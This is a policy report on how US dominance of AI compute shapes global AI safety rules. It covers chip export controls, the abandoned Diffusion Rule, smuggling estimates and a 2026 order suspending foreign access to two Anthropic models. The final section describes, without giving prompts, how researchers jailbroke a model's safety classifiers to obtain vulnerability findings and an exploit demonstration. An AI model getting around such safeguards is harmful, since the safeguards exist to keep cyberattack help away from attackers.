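# How the concentration of computing power shapes which countries can influence AI safety rules

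## Who holds the computing power behind advanced AI

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of the world's compute is in the United States, and China has the second-largest share, far behind. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, require an enormous amount of compute, so most of the companies that build them (frontier developers) are based in the same two countries.

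Governments have begun to write rules for advanced AI models because of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm from misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons, or from loss of human control. Such harm would reach beyond the country whose company built the model. Yet nearly all other countries have little computing power and no frontier developer, so they may have to live with whatever rules Washington, and perhaps Beijing, write. Whether they do depends on how unevenly computing power is distributed, who controls it, and what other governments have to bargain with.

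### From chip design to user

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its output improves. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, explains that AI chips are processors built to do the huge quantities of arithmetic this requires in parallel. A frontier project uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, and a single AI chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven running continuously. At the leading AI companies whose spending Epoch AI could break down, chips and the time to run them made up 54% to 62% of the total.

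The computing power used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Finished models also use computing power each time they answer a user. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that the energy a popular model uses to answer users can, within months, exceed the energy used to train it.

Nvidia is the best-known designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design their own. Nearly all of these companies rely on one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the chips and joins them to fast memory that comes mostly from two South Korean companies and one American one. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that any of them can halt the steps that follow. American export controls,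 laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or services abroad or to foreign nationals without a license, restricted Huawei's access to TSMC. Huawei now relies on a separate manufacturing chain that supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Finished chips go into data centers, many of which belong to cloud companies that rent out computing power. A developer rents chips, trains a model on them, and sells access over the internet. Some developers instead publish the trained parameters, and anyone with enough chips can then run these open-weight models without asking the developer.

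### Counting national shares

Chips vary widely in computing power, so simply counting them is misleading. Epoch AI converts each stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Its *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the figure for an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the task. According to Stanford HAI, the world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

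Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest national shares, from October 2026. It reports that 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The figures are based on customs records, which can show where chips go because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the last stage of manufacture. A Taiwanese news report on the release, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, almost twice its share by performance, because it relies more on weaker chips and faces export controls on the strong ones.

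Customs records are incomplete, and smuggling makes them more so. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. If the median is right, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, or 12% of the world's 17.1 million. At the top of the smuggling range, its share would be nearer 17%, and the United States would still hold several times as much.

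Other researchers look at data centers instead of chip shipments. Epoch AI earlier compiled a list of large clusters, which are groups of linked AI chips, and added up their performance. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) gathered public evidence on 9,946 data centers worldwide. They used features such as cooling and power density to identify the ones meant for AI, and estimated how much electricity each can draw.

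| What the researchers counted | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of known large clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of AI data centers, planned for 2030 | 73% | 5% | Xie and colleagues |

The American share is nearly the same in every row, and in 2024 it was already 67%, also measured by power capacity. China's share varies a lot and depends more on the methods used. The cluster list predates the 2026 surge in American deliveries and contains only verified systems. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, treat the list's Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure. The 5% is probably too low for a similar reason, since Xie and colleagues could include only expansion plans that companies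 or governments had made public. One would expect China's share of power to exceed its share of compute, because weaker chips need more electricity for the same work.

Two other counts are easier to find but less useful. The first is the number of data centers of all kinds, which is 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China. Stanford HAI, which published these figures, cautions that they ignore size and use. The second count covers only the largest AI sites. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had three of the sixty-odd largest in July 2026, but all the sites on that list together account for only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

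All these figures describe where chips are, not who owns them. Epoch AI estimates from company disclosures and analysts' reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The similarity to the 72% above is a coincidence, since these companies also own data centers abroad and other owners have chips in the United States.

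OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in data centers outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and a check against sanctions lists. Epoch AI leaves this rented compute out of its smuggling estimate. American cloud companies also host open-weight models, including Chinese ones, for their customers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead is helping Chinese models spread.

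A government may have chips on its territory that a foreign company owns and a third country's developer uses. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but operations on Swiss soil to only one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its own firms and four on its territory. According to the report, neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

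A country's output of AI models does not closely track its stock of compute. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models produced by American institutions in 2025, 30 by Chinese ones and 5 by South Korean ones, a much narrower gap than the one in chips. However, "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and the American models on the list took more compute to train, as far as outsiders can estimate.

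### What it means to shape a rule

A safety norm is any binding or voluntary standard for how companies build, test, release or withhold advanced AI that is meant to limit catastrophic risk. Examples include a law that requires tests before release and a promise that developers sign at a summit. Rule-makers are states that shape the content of a rule, while rule-takers must accept rules that others wrote. Outside AI, Norway is a rule-taker because it belongs to the European Union's single market but not to the Union, and it applies a large body of EU law on which it has no vote.

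Most states fall somewhere between those extremes, so it helps to split influence into four levels. Suppose governments are discussing a norm requiring developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and one small country worries that nobody tests in its language.

- Being heard: its delegate raises the problem at a meeting, and other governments respond.
- Setting the agenda: the meeting takes up testing in smaller languages as an item of its own, which it would not otherwise have done.
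- Shaping the text: the final document contains a clause on such tests, in words close to the ones the country proposed.
- Changing what developers do: a frontier developer runs the tests, and holds back or repairs a model that fails them.

A state can reach the lower levels of influence without reaching the higher ones. Many international documents, for example, contain clauses that no company has ever acted on. A state can also skip the lower levels, because a government with authority over a developer can change that developer's conduct without any international text.

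The choice of forum for writing a norm also matters. Some people prefer a narrow coalition, in which a few chosen states make the rules, while others prefer a universal forum open to all states. They usually disagree about whether effectiveness or legitimacy is more lacking. A rule is effective if it reduces the risk it targets, and legitimate if those subject to it have good reason to accept it as rightly made. A deal on testing between the two countries with most of the chips could be very effective, but the rest of the world could still fairly object that no one had consulted them.

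### How compute could become power over rules

The simplest way for a country to influence AI safety rules is through ordinary law. A government has authority over the companies, chips and data centers in its jurisdiction, so it can require developers to report on their models, submit them to testing or delay a release. Compute is a convenient basis for such rules because it is physical, expensive and possible for outsiders to estimate. Several governments already impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of it.

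Rules of this kind also affect countries that use the models but don't make the rules. A hospital in Kenya that buys access to an American model gets one built under American rules, even if Kenya's parliament disagrees with them. If the United States requires no tests, other countries that depend on American models have to live with that decision too.

Dependence also gives a government power over people outside its territory. *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article in *International Security* by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that global networks tend to grow unevenly because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. As a result, most traffic flows through a handful of hubs, many of them in the United States, although many people had expected globalization to scatter power. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what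 passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after the prison design in which one guard can observe every cell. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to tell one another about payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions, which the United States had pushed hard for, and Iran lost much of its access to international payments. Their other case is the internet, where American agencies could collect a great deal of data through American companies, but the United States had no comparable legal means of cutting a country off. A state therefore needs both a hub on its soil and the laws and agencies that let it use the hub.

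Five companies own most of the computing power behind advanced AI, and all five are under one government's jurisdiction. A cloud company knows who its customers are and roughly how much computing each one rents, which is information a government might demand. Governments can also cut off supply by stopping chip shipments, ending cloud rentals or blocking access to the models themselves.

These measures would take effect at very different speeds. Cutting a bank off from SWIFT works the same day, but a chip already in a foreign data center keeps working after sales are banned. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically remains in use for training frontier models for about four years after its release, so a ban on chip sales would take years to push a country's developers away from the frontier. Ending cloud rental or model access would hurt them immediately.

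The power to deny others chips may give a government only limited influence over AI safety rules. Denying chips is a crude way to settle what a testing standard should contain, and a government may prefer to use this power in trade or military rivalry. Frequent use also weakens it. Farrell and Newman expected targets to look for ways around the hub, and Huawei's separate manufacturing chain is one example, though so far a narrow one.

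Other states are not empty-handed either. Several of them are middle powers, states with real economic or technical weight that are neither the United States nor China. Between them, the countries outside the United States can bring the following:

- China has a rival supply of chips and models, which it can offer to countries that do not want to depend on American ones.
- The United Arab Emirates and other hosts have foreign companies' data centers on their soil, though scholars dispute how much authority that gives them.
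- The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have companies at chokepoints in the chip supply chain.
- The European Union has a large market, and it can set conditions for selling there.
- Britain and others have testing expertise in AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks (Britain now calls its own the AI Security Institute).
- Governments that host summits have the power to convene, which means choosing the guests and much of the agenda.
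- Every member of the United Nations has a vote in its General Assembly, and there a country without a single AI chip counts for as much as the United States.

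## American chip export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

For years the United States has used its hold on the chip supply mainly to keep advanced chips out of China. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms on which every other country could buy them. The new administration abandoned the rule four months later, two days before companies had to start complying. The rule still matters because it was a detailed attempt to attach conditions to chips that other states need.

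### How American law reaches chips made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. TSMC makes most of the controlled chips in Taiwan, and many go to a third country without entering the United States. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made chip if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. TSMC's plants use American machines, so a German company that designed an AI chip and had TSMC make it for a Brazilian customer would still have to follow American rules.

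Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes a short history of the controls. The earliest ones covered chipmaking machines or named companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of all chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed under the limits, and a year later the department tightened the limits. Since November 2023, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China have also needed a license for advanced chips when they operate outside China, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking machines under their own laws.

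### Three groups of countries

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text in an archive of AI laws, starts from a license requirement for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world. What happened next depended on the country:

- Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could import chips without a license or a limit, once they had signed a certificate about how they would use them.
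- Buyers in Macau and in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Iran and North Korea, could expect a refusal.
- Everyone else, about 120 countries by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, could import chips up to a cap.

The location of a company's headquarters mattered as much as the location of its data center. The German subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, could not use the exemption for allies.

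The list of allies included ten members of the European Union and left out 17, among them Poland, Portugal and Austria. A company in Berlin could therefore have bought as many chips as it liked, while one in Warsaw would have had to apply for a license, even though both are in the EU's single market.

### What the cap allowed

The rule measured chips by total processing performance, a score based on computing power. Each country in the middle group could import chips totaling 790 million points from 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap equaled roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterward. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward the cap.

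There were several ways to get more. White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) converts most of the limits into numbers of advanced chips:

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | Counts toward the country's cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchases | about 1,700 chips per buyer per year | no |
| Ordinary licenses | 50,000 chips per country | yes |
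| Ordinary licenses, if the government signs an agreement with Washington | 100,000 chips per country | yes |
| Approved "national" operator | 320,000 chips per company in each country by 2027 | no |
| Approved "universal" operator, from the United States or an allied country | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one country | no |

The largest known AI cluster in March 2025 was Colossus, which the American developer xAI had built in Memphis. It held 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Malaysia, which was in the middle group, could have bought enough chips through ordinary purchases over three years to fill about a quarter of Colossus, or half with an agreement with Washington. By the end of 2025, xAI as a whole had about 660,000 H100-equivalents, 13 times Malaysia's cap without an agreement.

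Malaysia could still have hosted a large data center through an approved operator. A universal operator that owned 2 million H100-equivalents worldwide could have placed 140,000 of them there, nearly three times the national cap. Companies from the middle group could become national operators, but only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could revoke their status if either government ended it. A country in this group that wanted many chips thus needed either a foreign company approved by the United States or its own agreement with the United States.

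### Conditions for approved operators

Approved operators had to accept a long list of conditions, many of them ordinary physical security measures. Server rooms could not have windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion detection system. An accredited assessor had to certify each year that the site met the security standards the American government applies to its own sensitive cloud services. Operators also had to vet staff, exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government or military, and count their chips for BIS twice a year.

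An operator also had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips from Chinese companies, and to report joint ventures with those companies. A Gulf or Brazilian company that wanted the larger allowance would have had to give up Huawei's AI chips, even if its own government did not object to them.

Some of the rule's conditions restricted how operators could use their chips. An operator needed permission from BIS to train a model above the rule's computing threshold outside the United States and the 18 allies, or to rent chips for training such a model to a company from any other country. It could still let customers use finished models. Operators also had to prevent their chips from being used to support censorship, unlawful surveillance and other human rights abuses.

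### The control on model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Diffusion Rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, that were trained with at least 10^26 operations. A company needed a license to send such weights to any other country, with exceptions for American and allied companies. BIS would normally refuse a license if the recipient was based outside the United States and its allies. A version of the foreign direct product rule also applied to weights produced abroad, so an Indian company that trained such a model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips would have needed an American license to send the weights to Singapore.

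The rule exempted open-weight models, and the best of them helped determine which closed models needed a license. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that a closed model less powerful than the best open one needed no license, even if its training used more than 10^26 operations. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop theft, since there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free to download. But it also meant that a Chinese developer could have loosened an American control by publishing a strong model.

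### Consultation, protest and withdrawal

The White House fact sheet mentions ten months of engagement with members of Congress, industry, and foreign allies and partners, but it names no government and attributes no provision to a foreign request. BIS issued the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented on it. Federal Register (2025) records 67 comments by the close of the comment period in May.

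On the day the rule was released, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, two members of the European Commission, objected to its limits on chip exports to some EU states. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the rule's country groups to classes of travel, in which a country in the middle group could upgrade to business class but not to first class. Even a government that signed every agreement on offer could not join the 18 countries in the top group.

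The Trump administration announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule's requirements would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status."

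The second reason was a complaint the middle group had made itself. It is hard to tell how much foreign protest mattered, because American chip and cloud companies also stood to lose sales, and the new administration rejected its predecessor's AI policy in general. The announcement contains no objection to the security conditions themselves and no discussion of the risks that the control on model weights was meant to reduce.

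### What governs chip exports now

BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's new requirements in May 2025 but did not formally remove them until November 19, 2026, when another interim final rule took effect. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, the 2026 rule removed the caps and the control on model weights but kept the Diffusion Rule's extension of the foreign direct product rule to chips bound for any country.

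The November rule is mostly about Chinese companies renting chips abroad, which American rules had generally allowed. A seller now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million points of processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s, to companies from China or another embargoed country. Data centers already serving such customers above that level have 90 days to get a license. Linked sites can count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting up a customer's computing.

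The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on to other countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). American companies can still send chips to their own data centers in the five countries without a license if the exporters report the shipments. This exemption favors companies that already have a large presence abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that American operators ran 48% of the data center projects outside the United States in its sample, measured by investment value.

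The November rule also restored older license requirements for countries already on American lists of security concerns. Some governments, notably in the Gulf, have negotiated their own chip agreements with Washington. Poland and Portugal need no license for ordinary purchases and are better off than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule. It is less clear whether Malaysia and Brazil are better off, because they have lost a published allowance and now depend on decisions about individual applications.

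China can now buy some chips that it could not buy before. In April 2025 the administration barred sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It soon lifted the ban, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. By late 2025 Nvidia had permission to sell the stronger H200 to vetted Chinese customers. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that President Trump had first asked for 50% of the proceeds and settled for 25%.

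Few of these chips had arrived by the summer of 2026. The head of BIS told Congress in July that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also limiting imports: it had restricted the H20 after the American ban ended, and in August it admitted the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, under case-by-case licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so one Chinese company may now be able to buy twice as many chips as the Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed a whole country such as Malaysia.

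### How many chips get through anyway

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, a figure that combines two calculations. One starts with chips allegedly diverted from the legal market. Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of that total came from two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. Epoch AI then lowered the figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

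The other calculation starts with sales inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. It multiplies the number of vendors, which reporters had tried to count, by a range for how many chips each vendor sells in a year, giving a median of about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first, and has 90% confidence in the resulting range.

The lower end of the range is the best supported. The medians depend heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI assumed was between 10% and 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is close to earlier estimates, including one by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. But this is only weak confirmation, because the vendor-based calculation follows the center's method. Even the bottom of the range, 290,000, is almost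 six times what the Diffusion Rule would have let Malaysia import under ordinary licenses in three years.

Tighter rules can also make smuggling more profitable. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in about three months during the 2025 ban on the H20. In December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admitted to congressional investigators that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but maintained that it had not known (Gioino, 2026, *Troubling and potentially telling*). At a Senate hearing that week, senators from both parties asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

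### Whether the controls were also a safety norm

The Diffusion Rule had some of the content of a safety norm because it addressed catastrophic risks. Its preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warns that advanced models could help people without expert training build chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks. Stealing a model's weights is one way for an attacker to obtain these abilities. The rule would have made theft harder by requiring operators to keep the weights of the most advanced closed models on dedicated machines and to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them.

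The AI Diffusion Rule did not require developers to test models or hold back dangerous ones, and none of its conditions dealt with loss of human control. A developer in California could have trained any model and published the weights. The rule limited where a company could build a frontier model and who could own it, which has little to do with how safe the model is. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the aim as setting export and security terms for the world's AI market. That seems accurate, and those terms protected model weights but included little else that bears on catastrophic risk.

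Even that part never took effect, because the deadlines for the weight security requirements fell after the withdrawal. The stated purpose of the November 2026 rule is to stop companies from using rented chips to get around American restrictions. The sales to China have weakened the security argument for the controls. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the 15% deal, saying "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips". The government can still use export control law to restrict models directly, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models.

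Other governments had little influence over the AI Diffusion Rule or its withdrawal. The 18 allies got favorable treatment and may have asked for it, but the published record does not show that any of them shaped the text. The middle group was heard and perhaps had slightly more influence than that, since the US government cited its grievance as a reason for dropping the rule. None of these countries obtained a replacement rule.

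The five countries named in November 2026 had even less chance to object. BIS issued the rule without prior notice and is taking comments until January 19, 2027, two months after it took effect. Malaysia and Brazil can ask for changes, but the rule already binds their companies. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule.

China has more practical influence than any of them because it decides how many of the licensed chips to let in. So far it has used that power to protect its own chip industry.

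## The June 2026 order cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. Earlier controls had covered chips and the machines that make them, and the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights had never taken effect. The June order took effect immediately, and for two weeks no customer, American or foreign, could use either model. Most had to wait 18 days or more.

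### Who could use Mythos before the order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That ability could help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Anthropic instead gave selected organizations access for defensive work through a program called Project Glasswing.

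*Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a 2026 report from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, says the first participants were the US government and a handful of mostly American companies. Australia got access two months late. Its electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, had to negotiate for it, according to *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*, an article in The Strategist, an Australian think tank's commentary site. The article also mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos for offensive operations against foreign adversaries. If those reports are correct, the US had its own reasons to limit allies' access to it.

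Around the beginning of June, Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. American allies may have felt some relief at this, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, but any relief lasted less than two weeks.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Federal agencies would have up to a month to examine a model's national security risks before the public could use it. The order gave the administration until August to create standard benchmarks for security risks. It did not give any agency the power to stop a release.

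### The directive of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like work on a cyberattack. Anthropic made the classifiers strict enough to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

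On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to the two models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered its own foreign employees, and that the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone by 10:29 p.m., when ABC News published the Associated Press report as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

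The order worked faster and more completely than chip controls ever had. Smugglers get around chip controls, and chips already abroad keep running, but Anthropic's foreign customers had no copies of the models to keep using.

### How an export control reached an online service

A person who uses Fable 5 never receives the model. The weights stay on servers, which receive the user's question and send back an answer. It is not obvious that this counts as an export, especially if the user is in the United States.

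American export law defines exporting broadly. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the typical case is a foreign engineer who reads restricted designs at an American company. The June directive applied much the same idea to anyone typing a question into Fable 5. The Diffusion Rule had been narrower. It restricted where companies could send the weights of advanced closed models but let them sell access to finished models abroad.

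The government also did not need to identify any foreign users itself, because it could give the order to one company under its jurisdiction. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The only quick way to comply was therefore to cut off everyone. AI companies can usually tell roughly where a user is, unless the user hides it with a virtual private network, but they do not know users' citizenship, as *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*, from the Queensland University of Technology, points out. To obey the order exactly, Anthropic would have had to block a German student in Boston and keep serving an American on vacation in Berlin.

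The United States Studies Centre concluded that Washington has the legal standing and the political will to sort users by nationality. In practice, the June order did not separate individual users this way, because Americans lost access to the same models as the foreigners it targeted. This probably gave the government a reason to end the order soon. Foreign users may not have that protection next time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the American law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers to consider whether they need controls for users' nationality. If developers build them, the next order could cut off only foreigners.

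Sorting organizations is much easier. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of approved US organizations, while its foreign partners in Glasswing were still waiting. In the same week OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 model to only a small number of approved customers, all American organizations at first, because the government had asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls this a request, while Winter-Levy writes at one point that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" the company and at another that it barred the release. Either way, foreign customers were shut out without a public order they could read or challenge.

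### The security case and Anthropic's objection

The government did not publish its reasoning, so it has to be inferred from Anthropic's account, press reports and officials' later statements. The reasoning begins with the model that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share. If Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a set of safeguards, anyone who gets past all of them has Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also warned that Fable 5 without its safeguards "could be misused to cause serious damage".

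On June 10 a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated the model's safety controls, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Separately, Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the Amazon report prompted the directive. A bypass within days of release is a reason to worry that worse ones will follow, and a government that waits for a worse one may not act until after an attack on, for example, a power grid. The June 2 order was voluntary, but the government could already use export control law to bind a company the same afternoon.

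Anthropic replied that the bypass was real but trivial. The company distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behavior, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behavior. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 without finding one. Anthropic said the Amazon technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no frontier developer could release anything.

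Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The government had offered only verbal evidence, and the company thought the power to block unsafe models should come from a statute with a transparent and fair process.

The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence on either side, but it comes from Anthropic, which has a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That supports the company's view that this particular bypass was harmless, but it does not settle how much risk a government should accept from a model whose developer expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

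The order is harder to defend than the concern behind it. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one, and many of the people who defend hospitals and banks against hackers are foreign nationals. For that reason, security professionals urged the government to lift the controls. An order that barred foreigners but not Americans would have been a poor fit for a danger that had little to do with nationality, unless the government's main concern was foreign intelligence services, which it did not say.

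### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 began to return to customers around the world on July 1. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. The company described four:

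- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government partners will get earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's staff will help them test both before broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government a significant amount of compute for testing.
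- It will work with the government and competitors toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this continued work already under way, so it is difficult to say how much resulted from the order. Two changes were new. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

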